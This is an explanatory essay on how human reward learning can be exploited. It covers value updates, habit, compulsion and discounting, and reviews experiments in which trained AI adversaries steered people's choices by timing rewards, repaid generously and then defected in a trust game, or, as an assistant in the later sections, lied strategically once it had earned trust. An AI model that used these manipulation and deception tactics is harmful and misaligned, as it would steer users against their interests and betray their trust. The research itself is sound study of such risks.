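# Human learning vulnerabilities that an optimizing AI could discover and exploit

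## How people learn from reward, and what counts as a weakness

People learn from reward by repeating actions that brought it and dropping actions that didn't. Psychologists and neuroscientists can describe parts of this process with equations, and they also know a good deal about where it fails. A learning vulnerability is a regular feature of human learning that lets whoever controls people's feedback steer them into acting against their own interests or considered wishes. For example, a slot machine's maker decides when it pays out, and some players keep gambling money they would rather have kept.

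An optimizing system is an AI system whose training or operation adjusts its outputs to raise a measured human response. For example, a company might tune a recommender for clicks or train a chatbot on users' ratings. Either process keeps whatever raises the clicks or ratings. If exploiting a flaw in human learning raises them, the system can settle on outputs that do so, even if nobody at the company looked for the flaw. The system may therefore lack a designer who knows what it does to people, as the maker of a slot machine does. Whether this happens, and with which flaws, depends on how people learn.

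### Learning a value

Consider a commuter who sometimes opens a news app on the train. Let V stand for how rewarding she expects opening the app to be, from 0 (nothing worth reading) to 1 (a good story). Each time she opens it she gets some actual reward, r, and the simplest model of learning moves her expectation part of the way toward it:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error goes into the new expectation. With α = 0.5 and V starting at 0, four mornings might go like this:

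| Morning | V before | Reward r | Error r − V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 1 | +0.625 | 0.6875 |

Mornings 1, 2 and 4 brought equally good stories, but these raised V by 0.5, 0.25 and about 0.31. People learn from a reward in proportion to how unexpected it is. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, explains this with a soda machine. A buyer who gets two cans for the price of one becomes more willing to use the machine again, and if she gets no can she becomes less willing. When she gets the one can she paid for, the error is zero and she learns nothing, though she still enjoys the drink.

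What people learn to repeat can differ from what they enjoy most. Redish describes old experiments in which people could electrically stimulate sites in their own brains, and the stimulation they returned to most was not always the one they found most pleasant. Return visits are therefore an imperfect measure of enjoyment.

The order of rewards also matters, because each update reduces the weight of earlier ones. If the commuter finds a good story on three of four mornings, V ends at 0.875 when the empty morning comes first, but at 0.44, about half as much, when it comes last. The gap depends on the learning rate. At α = 0.1, the two orders end at 0.27 and 0.24. Someone who controls when the good stories arrive can therefore change V without producing any more of them.

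Redish also gives a fuller version of the error, δ = γᵈ[R + V(next)] − V(now), where R is the reward on reaching the next situation, V(next) is the value of being there, and γᵈ shrinks both according to the delay d. Because the value of the next situation adds to the value of the current one, a cue that predicts a reward becomes valuable itself. After enough good stories, the commuter values the buzz of the phone before she reads anything.

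### From values to choices

The commuter also carries a book, and she does not open the app every time its value is higher. Researchers usually model this with a rule they call softmax, which turns values into probabilities:

P(app) = exp(β × V(app)) / [exp(β × V(app)) + exp(β × V(book))]

The parameter β sets how strictly her choices follow the values. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very large β she nearly always takes the better option. Suppose β = 5 and the book has a steady value of 0.5. After the four mornings in the table, she opens the app with probability 72%. If the empty morning had come first, the probability would be 87%, and if it had come last, 42%. These numbers are illustrative, and two parameters can't fully describe how real people choose, but the example shows that a modest difference in timing can change which option she is more likely to pick.

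### Four routes to one action

An equation like this covers only part of what might be happening when the commuter reaches for her phone. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (Regier and Redish, 2015) describes four systems that can each produce an action: hard-wired reflexes, Pavlovian responses to learned cues, stored procedures, and deliberation. Individuals don't have to learn reflexes, so reflexes matter little here. The other three systems give four ways she could come to open the app, if we separate the learning of values from the habits it can leave behind.

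She may open it through model-free learning, which means she has learned the action's value from past rewards alone, without a model of how actions lead to outcomes. Suppose the paper's journalists go on strike. V stays at 0.69 until she has opened it on a few mornings and found nothing new, even if she has heard about the strike. Redish considers "model-free" an unfortunate name because the learner must still recognize what kind of situation she is in, and she can get that wrong.

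Model-based planning means choosing an action by working out what each option will lead to and what that outcome is worth now. The commuter hears about the strike, reasons that there will be no new stories, and takes out her book the same morning. Planning is slower and more flexible, but it depends on the planner's beliefs being accurate. Redish points out that a teenager who takes up smoking because he thinks it will make him attractive is planning from a false belief.

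A habit is an action that a situation triggers and that continues even when its outcome is no longer wanted. A commuter who has opened a news app on the train every morning for a year may still open it when she sits down, even after deciding that the news makes her miserable. Experimenters test for habits by making an outcome worthless and watching whether the action continues, a method called outcome devaluation. In *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014) propose that people start much unhealthy behavior because its harms are far off, that repetition makes it habitual, and that cues keep triggering it after people's goals have changed.

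When her phone buzzes, the commuter turns toward it and picks it up before thinking about whether to. This is a cue-driven, or Pavlovian, response, in which a learned signal triggers a built-in reaction such as approach or flight. She learned the habit of opening the app by doing it and being rewarded, but she already tended to turn toward promising signals and had to learn only that the buzz was one.

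All four look the same in the company's records, where each appears as one user opening the app once. A system can learn from those records without distinguishing the commuter who planned to read from the one who opened the app automatically.

The way a choice is presented partly determines which system controls the decision. Redish reports that rats will work harder for cocaine than for saccharin when each successive dose requires twice as many lever presses. But when the same rats are offered a lever for each at the same time, they reliably choose saccharin. The likely explanation is that deciding whether to continue engages stored procedures, while choosing between options engages deliberation. A feed that plays the next video automatically gives people the first kind of choice and a menu gives them the second, though generalizing from rats to phone users is a large step. Regier and Redish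 add that stress and mental load shift behavior toward the automatic systems. Those systems aren't inherently defective, since an experienced fire chief relies on fast, undeliberated judgment and gets the right answer.

### Compulsion

Compulsion is repeated behavior that a person feels driven to perform even though it conflicts with their goals. The review *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* describes how addiction theories distinguish it from habit. Habit theories hold that a cue triggers the behavior without any thought of the consequences. Compulsion theories add that even direct experience of punishment no longer changes the behavior.

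A person can behave compulsively and still be able to stop. Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, list the signs that clinicians look for: particular places, people or situations trigger the behavior, the person feels driven to it in spite of herself, and holding back gets harder with time. None of these requires an irresistible desire. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often perform their rituals with great care, and many learn in therapy to put off washing their hands for longer and longer. Henden and colleagues argue that compulsion raises the effort needed to choose something else. So a company cannot refute a charge of compulsive use by showing that its users respond to incentives or sometimes quit.

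Habit and compulsion also seem to matter later in addiction than reward valuation does. In the expert survey *A transdiagnostic dimensional approach towards a neuropsychological assessment for addiction*, 94.6% of respondents rated reward valuation relevant to a person's vulnerability to addiction. Only 14.7% rated habit relevant to vulnerability, but 97.1% rated it relevant to how chronic an addiction becomes. For compulsivity, the figures were 28.5% and 86.1%. The survey measured opinion, but its results suggest that a half-hour experiment could easily miss both habit and compulsion.

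### Ten points of failure

The idea that the decision system has many separate weak points comes from research on addiction. Redish, Jensen and Johnson listed ten in *A unified framework for addiction*, then replied to critics in a shorter article, *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008). They argued that rival theories of addiction each described a failure at a different point, so addiction would be a symptom with several possible causes. They were mainly concerned with drugs. The right-hand column below extends the list to cases where someone controls only information, timing and feedback.

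| Point of failure | What goes wrong | Reachable without a drug? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Departure from the body's balance | A bodily need, such as withdrawal, makes the substance a remedy | Hardly |
| 2. Shifted set points | The body adapts until the drugged state is its normal one | Hardly |
| 3. Reward-like signals | A chemical produces pleasure signals with no benefit behind them | Not by the direct chemical route |
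| 4. Overvaluation in planning | The person expects an outcome to be better than it will be | Yes, through information |
| 5. Faulty search | Thinking ahead dwells on some outcomes and skips others | Yes, through what is in view and when |
| 6. Misread situations | The person takes chance for skill, or two situations for one | Yes, through feedback |
| 7. Overvaluation in habit | The stored value of an action exceeds its worth | Partly, through feedback |
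| 8. Imbalance between planning and habit | Habit takes over too early or too often | Partly, through repetition and load |
| 9. Over-fast discounting | Later costs count for too little | Timing can use it; creating it is another matter |
| 10. Changed learning rates | The person learns too much or too little from each outcome | Uncertain |

The value update shows why number 7 is only "partly" reachable. In a model that Redish published in 2004, a drug adds its own contribution to the prediction error, and the error can never fall below that amount. If the drug contributes 0.2 and α is 0.5, every dose adds at least 0.1 to V, so V grows without limit. Ordinary rewards cannot do this, because in the simple update V is a weighted average of its starting point and past rewards. It never rises above the best reward the commuter has had (or her initial expectation, if that was higher). Clever scheduling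 can still hold V near the top of its range, well above the app's average reward.

Neal and Wood (2008), in *Linking addictions to everyday habits and plans*, objected that Redish and colleagues' list of ten vulnerabilities traced failures of habit and planning almost entirely to drugs, when ordinary psychological factors also disrupt both systems. Redish and colleagues accepted a related point from other commentators, that cue-driven responses add further vulnerabilities, so the list of ten is not final. They also conceded that nobody had yet shown that the list helps identify or treat particular groups of patients.

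Gambling is the best evidence that some of these failures can occur without a drug. Redish describes a 2007 simulation in which wins taught simulated gamblers that an action was valuable, while losses led them to treat the situation as a different one. A gambler who learns this way can explain away every loss ("that table was cold"), so losses don't reduce the value learned from wins. The simulated gamblers were especially susceptible to near-misses and surprising wins, which fits the observation that problem gamblers tend to have had a big win.

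### What counts as exploitation

The same methods can also help people. Contingency management, a treatment for drug addiction, rewards patients for drug-free urine samples. In one version, each clean sample earns a 68% chance of a prize worth about $1 and a 0.4% chance of one worth about $100. In another, the first clean sample earns a $2.50 voucher. Regier and Redish used cocaine users' statements about what they would buy at various prices to estimate that $2.50 should reduce use by 1.6%, and the $16.25 offered after a month by 17%. When they applied the same method to 27 studies, the treatment had worked better than predicted in 21, and the median prediction was less than half the observed effect. They suspect that a concrete alternative reward leads patients to deliberate again. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because the method uses one group's price responses to predict the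 behavior of quite different patients, including alcoholics. Still, small rewards on a good schedule appear to have helped people resist a drug.

An AI system exploits a learning vulnerability when it uses that vulnerability to raise a measured response and the resulting behavior goes against the person's interest or considered wishes, whether or not anyone intended it. The technique alone does not determine whether someone is being exploited. A clinic that runs a lottery to help patients stop using drugs is not exploiting them, because they came for that purpose.

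Unlike exploitation, ordinary persuasion gives a person something to weigh, such as a fact, an argument or a price, and it usually still works when she understands the method. The news app persuades the commuter when it tells her that her favorite columnist is back. If she has asked for a reminder to read one long article a day, a buzz at eight o'clock is a cue that serves a goal she endorses. But the app exploits her if she has resolved to read less and it holds back good stories, then releases them after mornings with none, because that pattern keeps her checking. This is still exploitation if every story is true and she enjoys reading them.

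A person's considered wishes are hard to determine. Persisting with something despite severe consequences doesn't settle whether it goes against them. Redish mentions Osip Mandelstam, who kept writing poetry after Stalin had sent him to the gulag for it. What people say doesn't settle the question either. Henden and colleagues discuss some skeptics who suspect that addicts profess a desire to quit partly to escape blame. A reasonable working standard is the wish a person holds when she knows how the feedback works, is away from the cue, and has had time to think. This standard can still fail, because a system that slowly changed what she wanted could end up with her sincere approval.

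### Three tests, with discounting as the example

A weakness in how people learn is relevant to AI if it meets three conditions. People must reliably show it, an AI system must be able to act on it through what the system controls, and exploiting it must raise a signal that the system's training rewards.

Discounting, number 9 on the list, is the tendency to value a reward less the later it comes. Story and colleagues give the usual formula as V = A/(1 + kt), where A is the reward's value if received immediately, t is the delay and k is the person's discount rate. Suppose an extra hour of videos at 11 p.m. is worth 4 to someone, a rested morning eight hours later is worth 10, and k is 0.25 per hour. At 5 p.m. the videos are worth 4/2.5 = 1.6 and the rested morning 10/4.5 = 2.2, so she plans to go to bed early. At 11 p.m. the videos are worth 4 and the morning 10/3 = 3.3, so she stays up.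 Under exponential discounting, which removes the same proportion of value for each hour of delay, her preference would never change.

People reliably show this pattern with money. In a meta-analysis that Story and colleagues cite, smokers discounted money more steeply than non-smokers by 0.57 standard deviations, a moderate difference. But a person's discount rate for money is a poor predictor of their rate for health. The pattern's role in causing harm is also disputed. Story and colleagues conclude that cues and changes in motivational state often trigger the lapses that the formula was supposed to explain. The six-year panel study *Risk, reward and loss in addictive behavior* leaves open the possibility that value-based decision-making has no causal effect on addictive behavior.

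A weakness can also count as reliable if it appears in only some people. The 2004 drug model predicts that animals will keep learning about a new cue for a drug even when another cue already predicts it. Redish reports that most rats did not do this with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to the drug did. An average over the whole group would have hidden these rats, but a system that adapts to individual users does not rely on group averages.

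An app can take advantage of how people discount future rewards by choosing when to prompt them. It doesn't need to change their discount rates, because a prompt at 11 p.m. gets a different answer from one at 5 p.m.

The answer to the last question depends on the measure the company uses for training. Training on minutes watched rewards the 11 p.m. prompt. If the company instead asked users at breakfast whether they were glad they stayed up, and trained on their answers, it would probably penalize the prompt, even though the users and their discount rates are the same in both cases.

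## Experiments in which an AI learned to steer human choices

A program that controls only the timing of people's rewards can learn to steer their choices. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) gave the first direct demonstration. The researchers trained programs called adversaries to produce a target behavior by setting people's rewards or stimuli. The adversaries contained no theory of habit, bias or trust. Each one received a score for what its opponent did and adjusted its moves to raise that score, much as a recommender tuned for clicks adjusts what it shows.

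### Training on a stand-in for people

The adversaries learned through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and changes its behavior to get more reward. This method needs a great many trials. For the first task, Dezfouli and colleagues compared 18 versions of the adversary, each with up to 900,000 training steps. Recruiting enough volunteers to make that many choices would have been impractical, so the researchers used a substitute for people and worked in four steps.

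1. They took records of people doing the task under ordinary conditions, with no adversary involved.
2. They fitted a recurrent neural network to those records. A network of this kind keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers that it updates after every choice and reward, so its next prediction can depend on everything that has happened so far. They called the result the learner model.
3. They froze the learner model and had the adversary play against it. The adversary read the learner model's internal state, set the next rewards, and scored whenever the learner model behaved as the researchers intended.
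4. They ran the trained adversary on new people. Now a person made the choices, and the learner model only followed along, updating its state from what the person did. This gave the adversary a running estimate of the person's preferences.

The fitting in step 2 minimizes a simple quantity:

L(Θ) = −Σ log π(a)

Here Θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π(a) is the probability the network gave to the choice a person actually made, and the sum runs over all choices by all people. A choice the network rated 80% likely adds 0.22 to the total, and one it rated 20% likely adds 1.61. The value update in the previous section assumes a particular form of learning and leaves only a couple of parameters to estimate. But a recurrent network can learn regularities that nobody specified in an equation, such as a tendency to switch sides after a loss. Even a small network can do this, and the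 one for the first task had ten units.

### Two squares with equal rewards

In the first task, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice they saw a smiley face (a reward) or a sad face. The Choice Engineering Competition used the same task. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would give a reward, and it could not change this afterwards. It was scored on how many times the person picked the target square, which the researchers had chosen beforehand.

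Dezfouli and colleagues required the adversary to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, because it could otherwise succeed trivially by always rewarding the target and never the other square. The software enforced this by blocking further rewards to a square that had used its 25 and forcing rewards onto one that had fallen behind.

The researchers fitted the learner model to data from 484 people in an earlier study, then tested the adversary on 157 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers chose the target on 70% of trials, a percentage the researchers call the bias. A bias of 50% would be neutral, because both squares carried the same number of rewards. If the adversary had no effect, a result this far from 50% would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The bias against the learner model was 76.4%, so about three quarters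 of the simulated gain carried over to real people.

A made-up game of eight trials, with three rewards on each side and the left square as target, shows how equal rewards can produce unequal choices:

| Trial | Square that would pay | Player picks | Player sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | Smiley |
| 2 | Left | Left | Smiley |
| 3 | Right | Left | Sad face |
| 4 | Right | Left | Sad face |
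| 5 | Neither | Right | Sad face |
| 6 | Right | Left | Sad face |
| 7 | Left | Left | Smiley |
| 8 | Neither | Left | Sad face |

The player has won three times out of seven on the left and lost her only try on the right. She has good reason to prefer the left, but only because she never saw the rewards assigned to the right square on trials 3, 4 and 6. To hide rewards like this, the adversary has to predict her next choice, and it uses the learner model to do so.

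Dezfouli and colleagues examined simulated games to identify the adversary's tactics. The adversary often began by rewarding the target on consecutive trials until the simulated player chose it consistently. It then assigned rewards to the other square while the player kept choosing the target, which the researchers call "burning" them. During this period it rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and hardly weakened the player's preference. If the player started choosing the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

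The adversary used another approach for players who tended to alternate. Such a player would try the other square, get nothing and return to the target on the next trial. The adversary placed a reward on the other square just after the player had left it. This account of the tactics is plausible, but it comes from reading simulations. The researchers did not remove one tactic at a time to measure its effect. They also compared the 70% with an even split and had no group of people playing a simpler schedule, so the experiment doesn't show how much a neural network adds to an obvious trick like rewarding the target heavily at the start.

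The steering probably cost the players very little. A player would collect 25 smileys, worth one cent each, whether they always or never picked the target. The task shows that a program can control choices through timing, which is only part of what exploitation requires.

### Why the human data mattered

Dezfouli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 players that used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that works essentially like the commuter's value update. As before, they fitted a learner model to the players' choices and trained an adversary against it. They then swapped the two adversaries' opponents.

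| Adversary trained to exploit | Opponent | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 73.4% |
| Q-learning | Learner model fitted to people | 58.1% |
| People's choices | Learner model fitted to Q-learning | 55.2% |
| People's choices | Learner model fitted to people | 76.4% |
| People's choices | 157 people | 70% |

Each adversary lost most of its advantage against the other kind of learner. Their tactics had been quite different. Against Q-learning, the adversary spread a few rewards for the target square over the first half of the game and gave the other square none. That alone kept the probability of choosing the target at 70 to 80%. It left the other square's rewards for the end, when it also rewarded the target more often to cancel their effect.

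The cross-test suggests that much of an optimizing system's power over people comes from data about them, since a standard theory of learning was a poor substitute. But no human played against the Q-learning adversary, and the 58.1% comes from the learner model. The Q-learning players also used a single set of parameters from an earlier study. A better theory of human choice might produce a much more effective adversary.

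### More errors from the same stimuli

In the second task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common one, such as an orange circle, but not for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare "no-go" shape appeared on 10% of trials, and the adversary could decide only which trials those were. Its score was the number of mistakes people made.

This adversary was "open-loop", meaning it received no information about what the player was doing. It worked from the trial number and the count of shapes so far. Even so, the 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made by people who saw the same mix of shapes in random order.

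People were more likely to press by mistake when they saw a no-go shape late in the task, so the adversary put more of those shapes toward the end. It could not put them all there, because people who see many no-go shapes in a row become alert to them.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Dezfouli and colleagues collected the random-order data before the adversarial data, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also excluded everyone with 32 or more errors from both groups. If the adversary pushed some people past that limit, the exclusion removed its strongest results from the average, and the true effect could be somewhat larger. The effect is modest in either case, but the adversary produced it without any personal data, so a weakness that most people share can be exploited with the same timetable for everyone.

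### A partner who repays at first

In the third task, people played ten rounds of an investment game. In each round, the investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples what she sends, and the trustee returns whatever share he likes. She gains only if he returns more than a third of the tripled amount. If she sends all 20 units, the trustee receives 60, and she gains 10 if he returns half but loses 5 if he returns a quarter.

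People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, which could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing against a trustee that repaid at random. These investors generally sent more after a generous repayment. A trustee trying to make money therefore faces a trade-off, because repaying more raises later investments but reduces what it keeps from the current one.

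The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and tested it on 209 people. It repaid generously early on, then cut its repayments sharply, returning nothing in the last round. If an investor sent only a fifth of her money in an early round, it returned as much as 75%, apparently to encourage larger investments. It earned significantly more than the random trustee had. The researchers rewarded it only for the money it kept and did not specify a repayment pattern. It learned this one in training because people's investments made it profitable.

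A second adversary, tested on 155 people, aimed to make the two players' total earnings equal. When an investor sent 10 units, it returned about 30% of the 30 it then held, which left each player with roughly 20. When an investor sent fewer than 5, no repayment could close the gap, because she had already kept more than the trustee received. So this adversary also repaid generously in the early rounds, to raise investments to a level where it could balance the earnings. It left a smaller gap in earnings than either the random trustee or the money-maximizing one.

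The two adversaries can thus start the game in much the same way and then use the trust they have gained differently, so a test limited to the first few rounds might pass both.

### Which people are easiest to steer

An average bias of 70% could mean that everyone leaned toward the target, or that some people always chose it while others were unaffected. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, addresses these individual differences. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the work twice in its 2026 program, with different abstracts, which suggests workshop papers rather than a main-conference paper. The work uses the two-square and go/no-go games and replaces a network of the type Dezfouli and colleagues used. Its data are therefore probably theirs, so it is better read as a reanalysis than as an independent replication.

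George and colleagues fitted networks with only four units, small enough to inspect. They examined where a network's preference would settle, called its fixed point, if it repeatedly received the same input, such as "chose this square, no reward". They report fixed points on a logit scale, on which 0 is indifference. In the two-square game, the fixed point after unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 under the adversary. If those figures are the log-odds of picking the same square again, then after a long run of losses a player would pick it 44% of the time under ordinary conditions and 75% of the time under the adversary. This fits the tactic of rewarding choices of the target only occasionally, which works only if people keep choosing it through the losses.

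The two abstracts of *Attractor Inversion* differ on how broad the change is. One describes adversaries as reshaping the whole pattern of a person's choices. The other reports that only responses to missing rewards shifted in the two-square game, while responses to rewards did not (p = 0.396). The narrower finding is more informative because it identifies which reactions are vulnerable.

In the go/no-go game, the fitted network's fixed point for no-go shapes moved from −2.81 to +1.32, while errors rose by only 2.2 per person. A large change in the network can accompany a small change in behavior because a fixed point describes the result of endless identical inputs, and players in this game almost never see several no-go shapes in a row.

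George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point at baseline predicts how far the adversary will move them, with a correlation of −0.60, and they classify 36% of people as resistant. If the prediction held, a company could identify its most susceptible users from ordinary logs, and an auditor could use the same logs to look for steering. The finding is less secure than it sounds, though. In Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary and adversarial data came from separate groups. If George and colleagues used those data, they can't have measured the same people's baselines before the adversary arrived.

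The other problem is that a strong negative correlation between starting point and movement can arise from arithmetic alone. If an adversary brings everyone to about the same final preference, the people who started lowest will have moved furthest, even if nobody has a stable trait of being easy to steer. The slope reported in the abstracts, −0.86 logits per logit, is close to the −1 that this would produce. Showing that susceptibility is a personal trait would require measuring the same people on two occasions, preferably in two tasks.

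### Bad advice from an AI teammate

People learn how far to trust a chatbot or assistant from its record of advice. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to exploit that learning. They put 75 university students into 25 teams of three, and each team answered 25 trivia questions in person with an AI assistant. After discussing a question, each student divided influence points among the team members and the AI. The team's score was the number of points given to whoever turned out to be right.

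For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and 75% accurate. For the last 15, a planning program decided in each round whether the assistant should give a right or a wrong answer. When the assistant lied, it agreed with the student who had been most accurate so far, if that student was wrong in that round, so the false answer had the support of the person the others had most reason to believe.

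Lying too often would have destroyed the assistant's influence, so the planner needed a model of how trust changes. Musaffar and colleagues tried two. One came from the psychological literature and treats trust as a random quantity with a Beta distribution:

trust ~ Beta(1 + wₛnₛ, 1 + w_f n_f)

Here nₛ and n_f count the assistant's right and wrong answers, and the two weights set how much each kind of answer affects trust. With both weights at 1, an assistant with seven right answers and three wrong ones has an average trust of 8/12, or 67%. One more wrong answer lowers this to 62%. The planner could compare that loss with the points the team would lose in the current round. The other model was a neural network the researchers fitted to the behavior of student teams, using accuracy over the last five rounds.

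Both attacks lowered the teams' scores. The drop was statistically significant for the neural network (p < 0.01) but not for the psychological model (p = 0.12), and the difference between the two attacks was also significant (p < 0.05). As in Dezfouli and colleagues' cross-test, the adversary with the data-driven model did more damage. The comparison is tentative because the groups had only 13 and 12 teams. The 2026 conference version of *Learning to Lie* adds that the psychological model "does not lag too far behind" at predicting whom people trust.

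Under the neural-network attack, the students gradually learned to give fewer points to the assistant's answers, but it had already hurt their scores by then. They did not learn to rely more on their best teammate. No group had an assistant that stayed honest for all 25 rounds, so tiredness or harder questions could explain part of the fall in scores, though these can't easily explain why one attack did more damage than the other.

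Musaffar and colleagues also had four language models from that period allocate trust by distributing the points, using the record of right and wrong answers and the teams' chat logs. All four also scored worse during the attack. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 dropped the most, partly because they started with higher scores.

The effect of a wrong answer also depends on which question the AI gets wrong. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues had 225 online workers identify birds with the help of an image classifier. They made the classifier fail on five of the first 16 pictures, chosen either at random or from the pictures that people tend to feel sure about. The workers then did ten more pictures, on which the classifier was always right. Those who had seen it fail on the easy pictures followed its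 advice less often afterwards (p = 0.031). They also reported less trust in it, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.07). How often people switched to the classifier's answer after disagreeing with it did not differ significantly.

This attack was meant to make people reject good advice, the reverse of what the lying teammate needed. But the finding suggests that an assistant that depends on its users' approval loses the most from mistakes they can spot, so training on approval should discourage those mistakes much more than mistakes on questions that users can't check. This is an inference from the bird experiment, which did not train anything on approval.

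Lu and colleagues then built an algorithm that estimates a person's trust from her recent decisions and times each attack accordingly. It beat simpler strategies, especially when each attack carried a moderate penalty, but it was tested only on simulated users. The position paper *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) also proposes attacks timed to a user's changing trust and tests them in simulation. Experiments with real people show that the placement of bad advice matters, but an algorithm that adapts its timing to each person's trust has worked on live teams only in the trivia game, where everyone learned the correct answer at the end of each round. Most advice doesn't get such prompt and clear feedback. Without it, an attacker would find it harder to keep its model of the user accurate, but the user would also find it harder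 to stay suspicious.

### From short games to products

All these experiments were short. A hundred clicks or ten rounds of investing can show how people respond to recent rewards, but they leave little time for a habit to form. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test whether the preference for one square outlasted the game, or whether people could resist the adversary once they knew how it worked. Those tests would distinguish a passing influence on choices from something closer to compulsion.

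The stakes were also tiny. Dezfouli and colleagues paid each participant 40 cents, plus a cent for every smiley face in the first task or every unit of money in the investment game. People who stand to lose a few cents have little reason to think hard, and they might notice a manipulative pattern sooner if it were costing them their savings. But small stakes may be realistic for an app, since people lose very little each time they open a feed or watch another video, and the losses add up through repetition.

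Paid online workers are also an unusual group. They know they are in a study and have an incentive to finish quickly, and some probably click with little attention. Inattention would make them harder to steer if they ignore the rewards, or easier if they follow the last smiley without thinking. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have done worse against humans than in simulation because the people it faced differed from those who supplied the training data.

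The rule of 25 rewards per square removed the easiest way to change people's choices, which is to make one option better. A recommender has no such rule, and much of what it gains from training may come from finding videos that people like more. The experiments isolate what timing and concealment can add when the total reward on each side stays fixed. They don't show how much timing and concealment contribute to a real product's success.

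Finally, the learner model can be wrong. It learns from people under ordinary conditions, while the adversary searches for unusual sequences of rewards that produce extreme behavior. Some of those sequences will be unlike anything in the data, which makes the model's predictions unreliable, so the adversary may end up exploiting a quirk of the network that no human shares. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this. They also propose running the adversary on people, refitting the learner model to the new data and repeating. They conjecture that this would often converge on the intended behavior, but they did not try it. A company that retrains a recommender on its users' latest clicks already runs a similar cycle, because those clicks show how people respond to the recommender's own choices.

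## Missed rewards and the attraction of patterns

The adversary that steered people between two squares could hide rewards because players never saw whether the other square would have given a reward. Many ordinary choices work the same way. Someone who gives up on a restaurant after two bad meals won't find out that it has since hired a better cook. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* explains that the name refers to a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and may never go near another one, whatever its temperature.

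### An option that starts badly

Suppose a person expects a reward of 0.5 from each of two options, and one of them happens to pay nothing the first two times she tries it. With a learning rate of 0.5, her estimate of its value falls to 0.25 and then to 0.125. If her estimate for the other option stays at 0.5 and β is 5, the softmax rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(5 × 0.375)), or about 13%, that she chooses the disappointing option next. The probability stays at 13% however good the option becomes, because she updates her estimate only when she tries it again. About a quarter of people in this position would not try it in their next ten choices.

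If the option has started to reward her every time, one more try would raise her estimate of its value to 0.56 and the probability that she chooses it to 58%, but she rarely tries it. A third unrewarded try would lower that probability to 10%. To keep her away from the option, someone who controls the rewards therefore only needs to withhold them on the few occasions when she tries it.

Overestimates don't last as long. Two lucky rewards would raise the option's value to 0.875 and its probability to 87%, so she would keep choosing it and soon learn what it really paid. Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people tend to underrate options even when, as in this example, they choose the worse-looking one less often instead of avoiding it completely. Most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability also underestimate an option's value. Better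 reasoning about the evidence does not solve the problem, because people collect too little evidence about the options they dislike.

The effect is strongest for risky and unfamiliar options. Denrell and March argue that it can make people look averse to risk when they are only reacting to a bad start. They also show that slower learning weakens the effect. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same two blanks lower the value only to about 0.41, and the person still picks the option 38% of the time. But a slow learner also takes longer to give up an option that really is worthless. After ten blanks in a row, she would still choose it 16% of the time.

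Real people can recover from a bad start faster than these numbers suggest. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) asked people to draw colored balls from two bags with identical contents. For the first 16 draws, a computer supposedly choosing at random drew 12 times from one bag and 4 times from the other, which misled people into thinking that the bags differed. People then chose the bag themselves for 84 draws. In one experiment, where each draw won either points or nothing, the 300 participants lost most of their preference within about a third of those 84 draws.

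In a second experiment, 301 people could lose points or lose nothing. When losses were rare, they still believed at the end that the bags differed, though they reported an average difference of only seven percentage points. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that people who avoid a loss credit their own choice for it, and so keep their low opinion of the alternative. A missed reward seems to discourage people less than a loss does, so a few early misses may not put them off for long. But nobody in these experiments made the less popular bag give poor results to people who went back to it.

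### The Choice Engineering Competition

The Choice Engineering Competition let designers arrange such disappointments on purpose. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) invited researchers to steer people toward a target option in the two-square game from the previous section, with the same 25 one-cent rewards for each option. The entry that drew the highest average share of choices to the target won.

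Entrants could compete in two tracks, which the organizers judged separately. In the static track, entrants fixed the sequence of rewards in advance, and every player faced the same one. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ such sequences. In the dynamic track, entrants submitted a program that set the rewards for each trial based on the player's earlier choices.

The organizers wanted to compare two ways of influencing people. "Choice architecture" uses qualitative principles from psychology, such as the power of first impressions. "Choice engineering" uses a mathematical model of how people choose and searches for the rewards that would shift the model's choices the most. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the difference with simulated players that learned by Q-learning. A rule of thumb, which put all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last, gave a bias of 55%. A fixed schedule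 optimized for Q-learning gave 64%. One optimized for a different model, CATIE, gave only 53%, so an engineer with the wrong model can do worse than someone with a simple rule.

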